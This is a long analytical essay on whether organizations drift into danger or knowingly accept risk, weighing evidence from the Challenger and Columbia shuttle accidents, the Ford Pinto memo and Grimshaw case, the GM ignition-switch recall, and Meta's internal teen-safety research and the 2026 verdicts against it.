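Vaughan attributes the long run of such decisions to three causes acting together. One, which she calls the production of culture, is that the people working on the boosters gradually came to share a belief that the joints were safe. The damage came irregularly. Several clean flights would follow a fix, or the damage would have a cause that nobody expected to recur, and once it became frequent it seemed routine. Everyone also expected an experimental, reusable vehicle to return with some problems. Managers did not force the belief that the joints were safe on the engineers, and those who opposed the last launch had themselves prepared the risk assessments for the earlier ones.

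The culture of production explains why they did not stop to find out more. NASA had sold the shuttle to Congress as routine transport that would largely pay for itself by carrying satellites. Staff were trying to meet the strict technical standards of the Apollo moon programme and a tight schedule while following a growing number of procedures. One manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on their joints. A booster sank if its parachute failed, which was expensive, he explained, but "on the joints, we were just eroding O-rings."

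NASA did stop flying for problems it considered dangerous. Vaughan's *System Effects* gives the example of a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. The booster engineers who opposed *Challenger*'s launch had also caused a two-month delay earlier. Schedule pressure seems to have mattered most for problems people had already classed as minor, since those could not justify the time and money for a proper investigation.

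Structural secrecy kept people outside the booster group from correcting its judgment. Before each launch, engineers presented their evidence to a four-level Flight Readiness Review. At the lowest level, they brought thick packages of charts and argued for a day. By the top level, the booster assessment was down to two pages and ten minutes and left out the ambiguous data, so doubts could disappear without anyone hiding them. Senior officials knew that the O-rings were eroding but depended on the booster group to tell them how much it mattered. NASA's internal safety staff relied on the agency for their budget, and an outside safety panel visited only occasionally.

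### The night before the launch

The January 27 teleconference linked 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. It began at 8:45 p.m. Eastern time, and Thiokol's engineers wanted a decision before midnight, when expensive preparations would start at the launch site. They divided up the charts and faxed them without checking them together. NASA managers found errors in the charts, which also contradicted parts of the engineers' argument. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, objected to the proposed temperature limit: "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"

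Thiokol's staff then left the line to talk privately. A senior vice-president told one of the managers to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Only the managers voted. When Thiokol came back on the line, it recommended launching. A NASA official asked whether anyone had anything to add, and nobody spoke. People at the other sites did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people elsewhere had expected a cancellation. According to Vaughan, all but one of the engineers left the call expecting more damage to the O-rings but no disaster.

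The engineers who opposed the launch already had the evidence that would have made their case. After the accident, two of the commission's investigators, neither of them an engineer, plotted O-ring damage against temperature for every launch and found a clear relationship. Nobody had thought to draw that chart the night before the launch. NASA's managers were used to arguments backed by numbers, but Boisjoly could say only that the cold was "away from goodness".

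### The objection about power

Allinson thinks that Vaughan turned a choice into an inevitability, and he calls her thesis the "cog in the machine" manifesto. The people who knew most about the O-rings had told the managers not to launch, and four of the managers reversed that advice in a vote that excluded the engineers. He also objects that NASA reversed the burden of proof, since managers should have had to show that the launch was safe. Nobody can prove that a launch is certain to fail, so a manager who demands such proof will always get permission to fly.

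He accepts that the rules may not have required middle managers to report the dispute to their superiors, but he calls this a "monstrous justification" for keeping quiet when seven lives were at risk. Senior managers later testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had known about the dispute. NASA also did not tell the astronauts about the O-ring problems. Vaughan's claim that nobody broke the rules answers the commission's charge of misconduct but not this criticism, because people can follow every procedure and still knowingly put others in danger.

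Allinson overstates some of his case. He says that nearly twenty engineers unanimously opposed launching, which is hard to reconcile with Vaughan's count of seven opponents among 15 working engineers. He also cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are inevitable in some complex systems and called them "normal accidents". Vaughan's book placed *Challenger* in that category, but Allinson says Perrow did not. This objection applies to the word "inevitable" and leaves most of her history of the boosters intact.

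Participants in the launch decision were less critical of the book. Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, and only Boisjoly disputed her interpretation. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. The others' approval is weak evidence for her interpretation, since her account criticizes them much less than the commission's did. Boisjoly had argued hardest against the launch, so he had the most reason to resent the suggestion that nobody could have acted differently.

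Vaughan's own writing answers part of the objection. She says that NASA's managers were unusually harsh that night and intimidated Thiokol's staff. In *System Effects* she faults the 1986 commission for not mentioning managers' power over engineers, and writes that the accident might have been prevented. She thinks people should be held responsible for the harm they do, but she maintains that the managers did not argue for a launch they knew was risky. She told *Astronomy* that they thought it was safe to fly and were as surprised as everyone else.

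Her explanation is convincing for the years before 1986, when engineers and managers generally agreed at each step and wrote down why. It is less complete for the night before the launch. Thiokol's managers had just heard a specific warning, and they changed their position after an important customer complained. They may have believed the older analysis, which their engineers had defended for years. But they had a motive to believe it, and a court could reasonably ask whether they had consciously disregarded a risk.

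### Other cases and the Columbia inquiry

One accident cannot show how often organizations drift into danger, and Vaughan found little other research on how people actually make such decisions. In the best count she cites, Grabosky found careful weighing in two of 17 cases. Even if those 17 had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 36%. Other researchers have asked managers how they would respond to the threat of punishment and found little or no deterrent effect. But in some of these surveys they told managers that the act was an offence and spelled out the penalties, which seldom happens at work.

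A second shuttle accident provided a better test. In her 1996 book, Vaughan had warned that NASA was again short of money and under pressure to perform, and that history was repeating itself. On February 1, 2003, *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing 81.9 seconds after launch.

Foam had been hitting shuttles for years, although the design did not allow for it. The Columbia board found that engineers had gone through much the same cycle with foam as with O-rings. They came to call foam strikes "in-family", meaning within their experience. After a large piece caused damage in October 2002, managers twice postponed the deadline for dealing with the problem, the second time until after *Columbia*'s flight. Most of the people in charge had changed since 1986, so the repetition is good evidence that replacing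 managers does not remove the cause.

The board was tougher on managers than Vaughan had been in her book. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the damaged wing. Managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" but didn't explain how, and without the images the engineers could not show that the damage was dangerous. As in 1986, they had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. The managers held the engineers to strict protocol but did not keep to a regular meeting schedule themselves. The board concluded that individuals remained accountable for their actions, but that NASA could not solve its problems with resignations and transfers.

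The board's agreement with Vaughan is not independent, because she worked on its staff as a researcher and writer, and its chapter comparing the accidents relies on her book. But its documents on the foam are new evidence. Before *Challenger*, booster engineers had documented their growing concern, and some disagreed with the official view in the last months. The board found nothing similar about foam. Drift had gone further by 2003, in the sense that fewer people seem to have noticed anything wrong before the launch.

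### What drift leaves in the files

We would expect people who have drifted into danger to say much the same thing in private as in public. NASA's staff mostly did. The booster group called the risk acceptable in its internal charts, and NASA told *Challenger*'s crew that the cold was not a problem. After *Columbia* was lost, the shuttle programme's manager held up a piece of foam at a press conference and said "We were comfortable with it", as the internal assessments had also concluded. Cigarette executives, by contrast, denied in public what their own scientists had told them.

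The files should also contain a reason for each step, written at the time, that colleagues could challenge. NASA had signed waivers, engineering charts and minutes listing the problems staff had closed. Such records are weaker evidence than a match between private and public beliefs, because a calculating manager can write reasons too. But sincere reasons usually have technical content that can be checked, and other engineers did check NASA's, though they started from the same assumptions.

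If NASA's managers did not knowingly accept the danger, they should not have been hiding it before the launch. News of the O-ring damage did circulate widely inside the agency before the accident. Afterwards, NASA did not tell the commission about the teleconference, and the hearings turned hostile when the members found out. But people may also keep quiet after an honest mistake, so this silence is weak evidence of what the managers believed before the launch. A private note from before the launch in which a manager expected the joint to fail would be much stronger evidence of misconduct, but Vaughan found no evidence that anyone had knowingly accepted such an outcome.

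## Car defects: the Ford Pinto memo and the General Motors ignition switch

Vaughan changed her mind about *Challenger* partly by asking what each NASA document was for. The same question matters for a Ford memo that compared the cost of preventing fires with the value of the lives saved. Many readers took it as proof that Ford had put a price on its customers' deaths and let them burn in the Pinto, a small car. The memo was about something else, although other Ford documents support much of the accusation. In a later case, over a dangerous ignition switch at General Motors (GM), the fullest account blames incompetence and knowledge scattered across the company, but GM commissioned that account.

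### The memo's arithmetic

Ford introduced the Pinto in 1970. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a collision from behind could crush it. In 1973 two Ford employees, E. S. Grush and C. S. Saunby, wrote a memo on deaths from fuel leaks and fires after crashes. Mother Jones' *11 vs burn death* (1977) printed their estimate of what a rule against such leaks would cost and achieve:

| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
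|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.06 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.47 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.53 million** |
| Cars modified | 11 million | $11 | $121.0 million |
| Light trucks modified | 1.5 million | $11 | $16.5 million |
| **Total cost** | | | **$137.5 million** |

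The memo gives a total benefit of $49.5 million and a total cost of $137 million. On these figures, the cost is about 2.8 times the benefit, so the change is not worth making. That result depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. With everything else unchanged, the benefit would exceed the cost if each death were valued at more than about $689,000, or if the modification cost less than $3.96 per vehicle.

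The usual interpretation comes from Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), in which the journalist Mark Dowie wrote that Ford had delayed cheap improvements for eight years because its cost-benefit analysis found them unprofitable. Academics adopted this interpretation. Vaughan (1998) cited the Pinto documents as a famous case that affirmed the amoral calculator model and described the calculation as part of a redesign decision, though she thought the evidence for the model as a whole was far from definitive. Even Gioia, a former Ford employee, relied on Dowie in *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (2013, first published in 1992) and gave the memo as a reason Ford did not change the tank.

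### A memo for the regulator

Gary Schwartz, a law professor, challenged this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). He pointed out that Ford had prepared the memo for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, which was considering a rule on fuel leaks when cars roll over. It did not concern the Pinto in particular, fires after rear-end collisions, or what Ford might have to pay in lawsuits.

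The memo's figures should have raised doubts. Ford was making about half a million Pintos a year, and the memo covers 25 times as many vehicles, roughly a year's sales for the whole American industry. The heading that Mother Jones printed above the calculation refers to a "Static Rollover Test", in which technicians slowly turn a crashed car over to see how much fuel escapes. The memo also dates from 1973, three years after the Pinto went on sale, so it cannot explain the original design.

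The $200,000 figure that Ford used was NHTSA's own estimate of what a road death cost society, and it consisted mostly of the victim's lost earnings. Ford had an obvious reason to use NHTSA's estimate in a reply to NHTSA, though one can object that the number is a poor measure of what a life is worth.

The memo is therefore evidence of how Ford argued against a regulation. A company doing that is likely to choose high estimates of the cost and low estimates of the benefit, so the memo may not show what Ford's staff believed about rollovers. It would be far more incriminating if Ford's managers had commissioned it to decide whether to fix the Pinto, but nothing suggests that they did.

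Schwartz also questioned the scale of the harm. Dowie had put the deaths from Pinto fires at 500 or more, while federal investigators counted 27. Schwartz found that the Pinto's overall record on fatal fires was about average, but that its record on fires after rear-end collisions was somewhat worse. A Ford manager told WardsAuto, a trade publication, that exploding Pintos were a myth, which is a stronger claim than Schwartz's findings support.

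### What Ford knew before it sold the car

The jury in the best-known Pinto case never saw the Grush-Saunby memo, because the trial judge excluded it. In May 1972 Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a larger Ford hit it from behind at 28 to 37 miles per hour. Gray died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns over his whole body. The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. The California Court of Appeal upheld the smaller sum in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), which sets out the evidence.

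Ford's engineers had seen the Pinto's fuel tank fail in crash tests, and had also seen some of the remedies. Ford tested prototypes and two production cars, partly to see whether the Pinto would meet a standard that regulators had proposed. At 21 miles per hour, the tank moved forward and leaked. In one test a bolt head on the axle housing punctured it, and in at least one, fuel entered the driver's compartment. According to Gioia, eight of 11 test vehicles had potentially catastrophic ruptures, and Ford had modified the other three to protect the tank.

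The fixes were cheap. A stiffer rear structure would have cost $4.20 per car, a smooth axle housing $2.10, a better bumper $2.60 and eight more inches of crumple space $6.40. Together, these $15.30 in changes would have protected the tank if a car the size of the one that hit Gray had hit the Pinto at 34 to 38 miles per hour. Ford wanted the Pinto to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000, and it was in a hurry. Gioia writes that Ford developed the car in about 25 months, when the industry average was 43, and had begun making the factory tools before crash tests exposed the weakness.

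Harley Copp, who had run Ford's crash-testing programme, testified that top managers knew of the danger and the inexpensive fixes but went ahead without the fixes to save money. Ford had forced him into early retirement in 1976. He said this was because he spoke out about safety, while Ford cited absences and poor work. A jury might reasonably have discounted his word alone, but the engineer who succeeded him admitted that the test results had gone up the chain of command, and an internal report showed what two vice-presidents were considering before Ford built Gray's car.

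Ford engineers presented that report at a product review in April 1971. They recommended waiting until 1976 to fit a protective "flak suit" around the tank or a bladder inside it, at $4 to $8 per car. The opinion gives the saving from the delay as $20.9 million in one place and $10.9 million in another. The report is much better evidence than the rollover memo, because the engineers were advising people who could decide what went into Ford's cars. Harold MacDonald, the vice-president who chaired the meeting, had enough authority over company policy that the judges treated his knowledge as Ford's.

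Even this report is less damning when read in full. It covered most of Ford's cars and concerned a standard not yet in force. The engineers wrote that seven further crash tests had made them more optimistic, and they hoped a stronger rear structure would make the flak suit or bladder unnecessary. A manager could have approved the delay believing the structure would be enough. But that is a poor excuse for the Pintos then on sale, because Ford had made none of these changes to them.

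The verdict against Ford is weaker proof of deliberate risk acceptance than the appeal judges' phrase "callous indifference to public safety" suggests. The judges were deciding whether a jury could reasonably have reached its verdict, so they had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to Grimshaw. The jurors had also applied the ordinary civil standard of proof, and the judges rejected Ford's request for the stricter standard that California now requires. Ford might have lost under that standard too.

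### The recall coordinator's view

Gioia joined Ford in 1972 as a business graduate who had protested against the Vietnam War and hoped to reform companies from within. By the summer of 1973 he was coordinating the company's recalls. He inherited about 100 active campaigns, more than half of them about safety, and also had to spot new problems. He looked for defects that came up often or had a directly traceable cause. A few reports described Pintos "lighting up" after low-speed collisions, but they met neither criterion. One report came with photographs of a burned-out car in which several people had died, and he filed it without marking it as special.

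Early in the job, he sometimes woke at night wondering whether he had left someone in danger. He soon learned to keep emotion out of the work, because he could have justified recalling most of the cars on his list. Then he saw a burned Pinto at a company depot and was horrified. He put the model forward for a preliminary review, but everyone in the department, including him, voted against a recall. They did not yet know about the crash tests from before the launch. The vice-presidents had seen the results, so this looks like structural secrecy.

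The second vote is harder to excuse. When the test results reached Gioia's office, the staff compared the Pinto with rival small cars and judged it "merely the worst of a bad lot". He and his colleagues again voted against a recall, although he writes that they had even stronger evidence that people would probably die. They had accepted a known danger because it was close to the industry's normal level. Gioia thought for several years that he had been right, but later concluded that he should have done everything he could to get the cars off the road. His essay is a recollection shaped by years of teaching the case, but he had little reason to invent a second vote that makes him look worse.

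Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, go further, arguing that nobody at Ford made a "decision" to market an unsafe vehicle. Using original documents and interviews, they explain the car as the routine product of separate departments, within a network that included the rest of the industry and its regulators. Gioia's first vote fits this explanation well, but the April 1971 meeting does not, because named executives received a report on protecting fuel tanks and put off part of the work.

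The disagreement is partly over what the executives were deciding. They may have believed the Pinto was about as safe as a small car could be, while knowing that a few dollars would make it safer. A court can call that conscious disregard if the risk was serious and the fix was cheap. But in 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over the deaths of three teenagers in a 1973 Pinto, even though by then NHTSA had declared the car defective and Ford had announced a recall.

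### Punishing the calculation

The appeal judges held against Ford its "cost-benefit analysis balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". Yet under one of California's tests for a defective design, jurors weigh the danger against the cost of a safer alternative. The state's highest court had announced that test about two weeks before the case went to the jury. A manufacturer may therefore have to defend its design in court with a comparison that would look callous if the company had made it beforehand. The judges could answer that Ford weighed lives against its own profits, whereas jurors applying the test weigh all the costs and benefits.

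W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who studies how people value risks to life, tested how jurors respond to such analyses in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000). Almost 500 jury-eligible adults read about a car company whose vehicles had caused deaths by fire, and recommended damages. In some versions the company had done no risk analysis, while in others it had compared the cost of a safer design with the lives it would save, using a lower or higher value per life. Participants were no more lenient when the company had done the analysis, and tended to punish it more. They also tended to recommend higher damages when the company had used a higher value per life.

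That last result is odd, since a company that values life more highly will install more safety equipment. Viscusi attributed it to anchoring, the tendency to be drawn towards a number one has just seen. A juror who reads that a company valued a life at $3 million may feel that a penalty must exceed $3 million to make any impression. *Ford Pinto*, an encyclopedia article, reproduces the further argument that jurors compare a small cost per car with the suffering of the one victim in front of them. They give less weight to the company having to spend the same amount on each of thousands of cars that never burned.

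Viscusi's participants gave individual answers to short written scenarios, while real jurors hear months of testimony and deliberate together. Exxon helped to fund the wider programme of mock-jury research that included Viscusi's work while contesting a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to rely on the research when it decided the case in 2008, citing that funding as its reason. The experiments are still useful, but an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

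If Viscusi is right, a prudent company lawyer will tell managers not to write such analyses down. Gioia recalls that Ford's legal office had already forbidden staff to use the word "problem" in public documents, even service bulletins, and that the approved substitute was "condition". So if a carmaker's later files contain no calculation, that is weak evidence that nobody made one.

The penalty, reduced to $3.5 million, was small compared with what Ford expected to save by delaying the flak suits and bladders. It would have taken four to six such awards to cancel those savings, depending on which of the opinion's two figures is correct. The award was about 0.045% of Ford's net worth of $7.7 billion, roughly nine times the percentage printed in the opinion. Bad publicity and the recall probably did more to change the calculation.

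### The GM ignition switch

No document from the GM case is as notorious as the Pinto memo. The defect was a weak spring mechanism in the ignition switch of small cars such as the Saturn Ion and Chevrolet Cobalt. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the key from "run" to "accessory". This shut off the engine, power steering and power brakes, which made a crash more likely, and it also disabled the airbags.

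Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, approved it in 2002 although the force needed to turn the key was below GM's specification. In one email he signed himself as tired of "the switch from hell", but he was referring mainly to electrical trouble. When drivers and test engineers reported stalling, GM classed it as a customer convenience issue, reasoning that a driver could still steer and brake with more effort. This was the most consequential mistake, because it meant a fix had to be justified on cost, like the fix for any other minor complaint. The stalling was public knowledge by 2005, when newspaper reviewers reported that a bump from a knee could stall a Cobalt.

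The problem passed through one committee after another. In 2005 engineers closed an inquiry into it after noting that the possible fixes would take too long and cost too much, and that none was an "acceptable business case". They apparently thought they were weighing money against annoyance, because they did not realize that the airbags depended on the key's position. Without that context, their note looks like the reasoning attributed to Ford. GM settled for a bulletin advising dealers to have customers take heavy items off their key rings, and offered a small key insert to those who complained.

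In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger mechanism but did not give the switch a new part number. The change made new cars safer, but GM did not recall the older ones at the time. When GM investigators later examined crashes in which airbags had failed to open, they noticed that the pattern stopped after the 2007 models, but they could find no record of a change to explain it. It is still unclear whether DeGiorgio meant to hide the change. He testified in 2013 that he knew of no such change, although he had signed the approval.

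GM's lawyers had some of the missing information. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper linked a fatal Cobalt crash to the ignition switch and the airbags. His report reached GM's files, but nobody acted on it. Staff lawyers settled claims one at a time, and outside lawyers warned them more than once that a jury might award punitive damages. The general counsel did not learn of the defect until 2014. As with the battery company's connector, GM can be said to have known the whole danger only if we combine what different people knew.

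Brooke Melton, a nurse, died in Georgia in 2010 after her Cobalt lost power. In 2013 an engineer working for her parents' lawyer compared her ignition switch with a newer one bearing the same part number and found that the parts inside were different. GM still did not begin a recall until February 2014, and the recall grew to about 2.6 million cars. The company at first linked 13 deaths to the defect, but a compensation fund it later set up accepted claims for 124 deaths.

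### An inquiry that the company paid for

In March 2014 GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor who chaired the law firm Jenner & Block, to find out why the recall had taken so long. In about three months his team interviewed more than 230 people and gathered over 41 million documents. His report to GM's board describes a company where nobody took responsibility for the switch, although everyone had some. Staff told him about the "GM nod", when everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan with no intention of carrying it out. He found no evidence that employees had knowingly traded safety for cost, and he cleared chief executive Mary Barra and the general counsel of knowing about the defect before the recall.

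Barra accepted the report, described "a pattern of incompetence and neglect", and announced that 15 employees had left the company. Incompetence was an embarrassing finding but also the more convenient one for GM, because negligence seldom leads to punitive damages and an explanation that blamed only people below the top executives protected those who had to respond to it. Jenner & Block had worked for GM for years, and Senator Richard Blumenthal called the result "the best report money can buy". A federal judge later let GM withhold the lawyers' interview notes as privileged, so the victims' lawyers could read Valukas's conclusions but not check what witnesses had told his team.

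These reasons don't justify dismissing the report. Valukas named employees, described their failures in detail, and gave plaintiffs and prosecutors a guide to the files. His account of the committees and the unchanged part number deserves considerable trust because it hurt GM, the client that paid for the report. His clearance of senior executives is less credible, because GM would have wanted that conclusion whether or not it was true.

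Federal prosecutors provided a partial check, since they could compel testimony and had no duty to GM. In September 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million and accept an independent monitor, and prosecutors deferred two criminal charges, wire fraud and concealing a defect from NHTSA. GM admitted that by the spring of 2012 some of its staff knew the switch could stop airbags from opening. The law required GM to tell NHTSA within five working days, but GM took about 20 months. During that time dealers sold used cars that GM had certified as safe but that had the defective switch.

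This admission does not fit a verdict of drift for the whole period. From 2002 until about 2011, the evidence mostly shows misclassification and scattered knowledge, though DeGiorgio's conduct may be an exception. After the spring of 2012, some people at GM understood that the defect could kill, and the company hid it from its regulator and from customers who were still driving the cars. Prosecutors charged no individuals. That is consistent with Valukas's finding that blame was widely spread, but it only weakly supports his clearance of senior management, because prosecutors would have had to prove a particular person's intent beyond reasonable doubt. GM's habit of letting committees share every decision would have made that difficult even if someone near the top had known about the defect.

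## Meta: internal research read by juries

GM's staff never combined what they separately knew about the ignition switch. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, employed researchers to study how its products affected teenagers, so its files contain far more direct discussion of the danger than GM's. In March 2026 two juries heard about some of that research and found that Meta had acted wilfully or with malice. Their findings are evidence of deliberate risk acceptance, but jurors do not explain their verdicts, and much of the research is public only in fragments.

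### From a leak to the courtroom

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Meta, then called Facebook, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The best-known page was a 2019 slide headed "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". The company responded by publishing the full set of slides with its own notes. The researchers had asked teenagers about problems they already had, so the figure applied only to girls who already felt bad about their bodies. It was also based on the girls' own impressions, which cannot establish cause.

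The heading therefore overstated the result, but a Facebook researcher wrote it for colleagues. A manager who read only the heading would have believed that Instagram was harming a third of teenage girls. Although the slide is poor evidence of the harm, it is better evidence of what the company's staff thought about it.

According to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026), the newspaper reports led a group of state attorneys general to investigate. In 2023, 29 states jointly sued Meta in federal court, and New Mexico filed its own suit that December. School districts and individual users also sued. Discovery in these cases produced internal studies, chats and presentations, and the first trials began in early 2026.

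### Warnings and decisions

Jurors in New Mexico heard expert witnesses discuss an internal Meta report from 2018. It described autoplay, endless scroll, low-value notifications and count updates as "addictive-like", according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). In his findings, Judge Bryan Biedscheid also relied on a May 2020 presentation, "Teen Fundamentals", which drew on nearly 80 of Meta's own studies. It described approval as a huge reward for teenagers and warned that their appetite for novelty and reward made them "very vulnerable". A diagram on another page showed fewer notifications leading to fewer sessions and less time spent.

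An August 2022 presentation called "Late Night Use" reported that, over one week, 18.3% of teenage Instagram users showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and 7.4% used the app at hours that probably cut into their sleep. Meta still kept endless scroll and autoplay, and its recommendations for teenagers continued to favour whatever they were likely to engage with. Its regular public reports covered content that broke its rules, but not how many teenagers used Instagram during those hours. The judge's findings do not identify any executive who read the 2018 report or either presentation, which makes them weaker evidence of a decision by senior executives.

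In June 2019 Meta tested which accounts Instagram recommended to adults who behaved like groomers (people who befriend children to abuse them). Teenagers made up 26% of the recommended accounts. Interpreting that figure requires the share for ordinary adults. If it was 25%, the system was recommending teenagers to everyone, and if it was 5%, the system was tailoring its recommendations to groomers' interests. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at the company, described roughly the second case to the jury. He said that the product was very good at matching people with their interests, and that for a user interested in little girls it would be "really good at connecting you with little girls".

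That result could have come about without anyone choosing it. Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on algorithms, testified that Meta commonly judged changes by very short experiments. If staff keep whichever version people use more, the product can move towards danger through many small changes, much as in Rasmussen's model. But drift explains how the problem began better than why it lasted. In October 2020, 16 months after the test, an employee wrote in a chat that the People You May Know feature was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the company's rules. The state argued that Meta was meanwhile publicly assuring users that teenagers were safe.

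The clearest decision by senior people concerned filters that imitate the effects of plastic surgery. Education Week (2026) reported that jurors in Los Angeles heard Meta had consulted 18 outside experts about the filters, and that the plaintiff's lawyer said all 18 had raised concerns. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, testified that the company had temporarily paused some of these filters after outsiders warned of possible harm to young girls, according to the Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*. The pause shows that the warning reached people with the power to act on it. When they ended the pause, they knew of a specific danger to other people. Whether they believed the danger was serious is less clear, because they could have thought the experts were guessing rather than relying on measurements.

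The Los Angeles jurors also heard about Project MYST, a study by Meta and the University of Chicago. It found that time limits and other parental supervision had little effect on teenagers' compulsive use, according to ProPakistani's *Research Shows Parental Control Does Not Help Social Media Addicted Kids* (2026). When Meta settled with the states in August, it promised stronger parental controls and said that all platforms should "empower parents", Scientific American reported. Such controls may help with other dangers, such as contact from strangers, but on Meta's own evidence they do little to reduce compulsive use.

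### The verdicts and the settlement

The 2026 cases are easy to confuse, partly because four of the results came from courts in Santa Fe, New Mexico, in two separate lawsuits. They also required proof of different states of mind:

| Date in 2026 | Claim | State of mind | Result for Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 24, New Mexico jury | Misleading users about young people's safety, and unconscionable practices | Wilful | Liable on both counts, $375 million |
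| March 25, Los Angeles jury | Negligent design of Instagram and failure to warn one young user | Knew or should have known; malice, oppression or fraud for punitive damages | Liable, $4.2 million |
| August 6, New Mexico judge | Public nuisance affecting young people | "Knowingly" for the version in the state's statute; no such requirement under common law | Liable under both, $567 million |
| August 26, settlement with 47 states | Harmful design, deception and collecting children's data | None decided | No finding, about $17 billion |
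| September 25, second New Mexico jury | Deceiving users about privacy and content moderation | Wilful | 26 of 29 statements deceptive |
| October, second New Mexico judge | Penalty for the September findings | Already decided by the jury | $25 billion |

In the first New Mexico case, jurors had to count violations by estimating how many people under 18 had used Meta's platforms because they had not been properly informed of the risks. They settled on 37,500 for each of the two counts and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation. The state had asked for more than $2 billion, based on an average of 208,700 teenage users, according to Dinzeo, Hughes and Swift (2026), in *Meta faces $375m penalty as jury finds liability*. The jurors' estimate was about 18% of the state's user figure, so they evidently did not accept that Meta had misled every teenager in the state.

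The Los Angeles plaintiff, K.G.M., said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. On the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), jurors had to decide whether Meta knew, or should reasonably have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors. They could answer yes even if they thought nobody at Meta had noticed the danger, so that answer fits drift as well as deliberate risk acceptance. The second *Verdict Form* is more informative because it records the jurors' finding, by clear and convincing evidence, that Meta had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", the California standard that includes conscious disregard of other people's safety. But the form did not require them to specify which of the three they had found, or which executive or document had persuaded them.

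The jurors awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta owing 70% of each and Google, which owns YouTube, owing the rest. They split 10 to 2 on negligence, according to the Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict*, so two of them doubted even the claim that was easier to prove.

Biedscheid decided the nuisance claim himself after a second phase of the New Mexico trial. He found that Meta had "knowingly designed" its platforms for maximum engagement, including in ways that harmed teenagers. This wording leaves some doubt about whether Meta knew about the harm or only that its designs increased engagement, although he also accepted testimony that Meta knew addiction was a concern. He ordered Meta to pay for five years of treatment and prevention, instead of the 15 the state wanted. He also barred it from recommending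 teenagers' accounts to adults they were not connected with, and capped teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram at 90 hours a month. But he refused to order changes to the algorithms, partly because the state's proposals were vague and probably violated the First Amendment.

The August settlement ended the federal trial in Oakland, California, about a week after it began and before Zuckerberg could testify. It is worth up to $17.1 billion, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026), or about 8% of Meta's 2025 revenue. The settlement is weak evidence of what Meta knew, because a company that expects to win may still pay a large sum to avoid a small chance of a much larger penalty.

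The $25 billion penalty arose from a suit that New Mexico filed in 2021, mainly about Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained data from about 87 million Facebook profiles through a personality quiz. The penalty was unrelated to child safety. Hendrix (2026) explains in *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta* how the jury arrived at 43,899,720 violations. It found 26 deceptive statements and counted violations according to the size of the audience. For each of the 11 statements in major news outlets, it counted 2.1 million violations, roughly the state's population. For each of the 15 that Facebook made through its own channels, it counted 1,386,648, an estimate of the state's Facebook users. At $5,000 per violation, the maximum penalty would have been about $219 billion, so the judge imposed roughly $570 per violation.

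Meta has said it will appeal the $375 million verdict, the $567 million judgment and the $25 billion penalty in New Mexico (for the penalty, Compton, *Meta ordered to pay $25B after jury finds it misled users*, 2026). The state's attorney general expects the appeal over the $567 million to take "months, if not years" (Raw Story, *Meta branded 'public nuisance' and bludgeoned with 'historic' $567 million judgment*, 2026). In Los Angeles, Meta said after the verdict that it was considering its legal options, and the trial judge had the final say over the damages (WCCB Charlotte, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*).

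### Meta's defence

Meta accused New Mexico of "cherry picking select documents". The complaint has some merit, as the 2019 slide shows, but it is hard to check for most of the other documents. Biedscheid quoted four pages of "Teen Fundamentals", a presentation of at least 74 pages. The diagram about notifications could be advice to send more of them, or part of an explanation of why they are a problem. Other pages might settle this, as the full NASA files did for some of the *Challenger* memos. The complaint is weaker for the 18.3% figure, because it comes from a presentation that was one of Meta's own exhibits.

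Meta also offered its research and safety work as evidence of good faith. Its lawyer Kevin Huff told the New Mexico jury that the company had often put safety ahead of growth, and that the state could not prove it had "intentionally lied". A company that cared nothing for teenagers would probably not have commissioned so many studies of them. Biedscheid acknowledged that Meta had made significant improvements, but noted that it made them during the litigation, when it had other reasons to act. According to MLex (2026), the states showed the Oakland jury internal documents indicating that a small share of teenagers used Instagram's safety tools. If managers knew this and still cited the tools as proof of safety, the research is evidence against their good faith.

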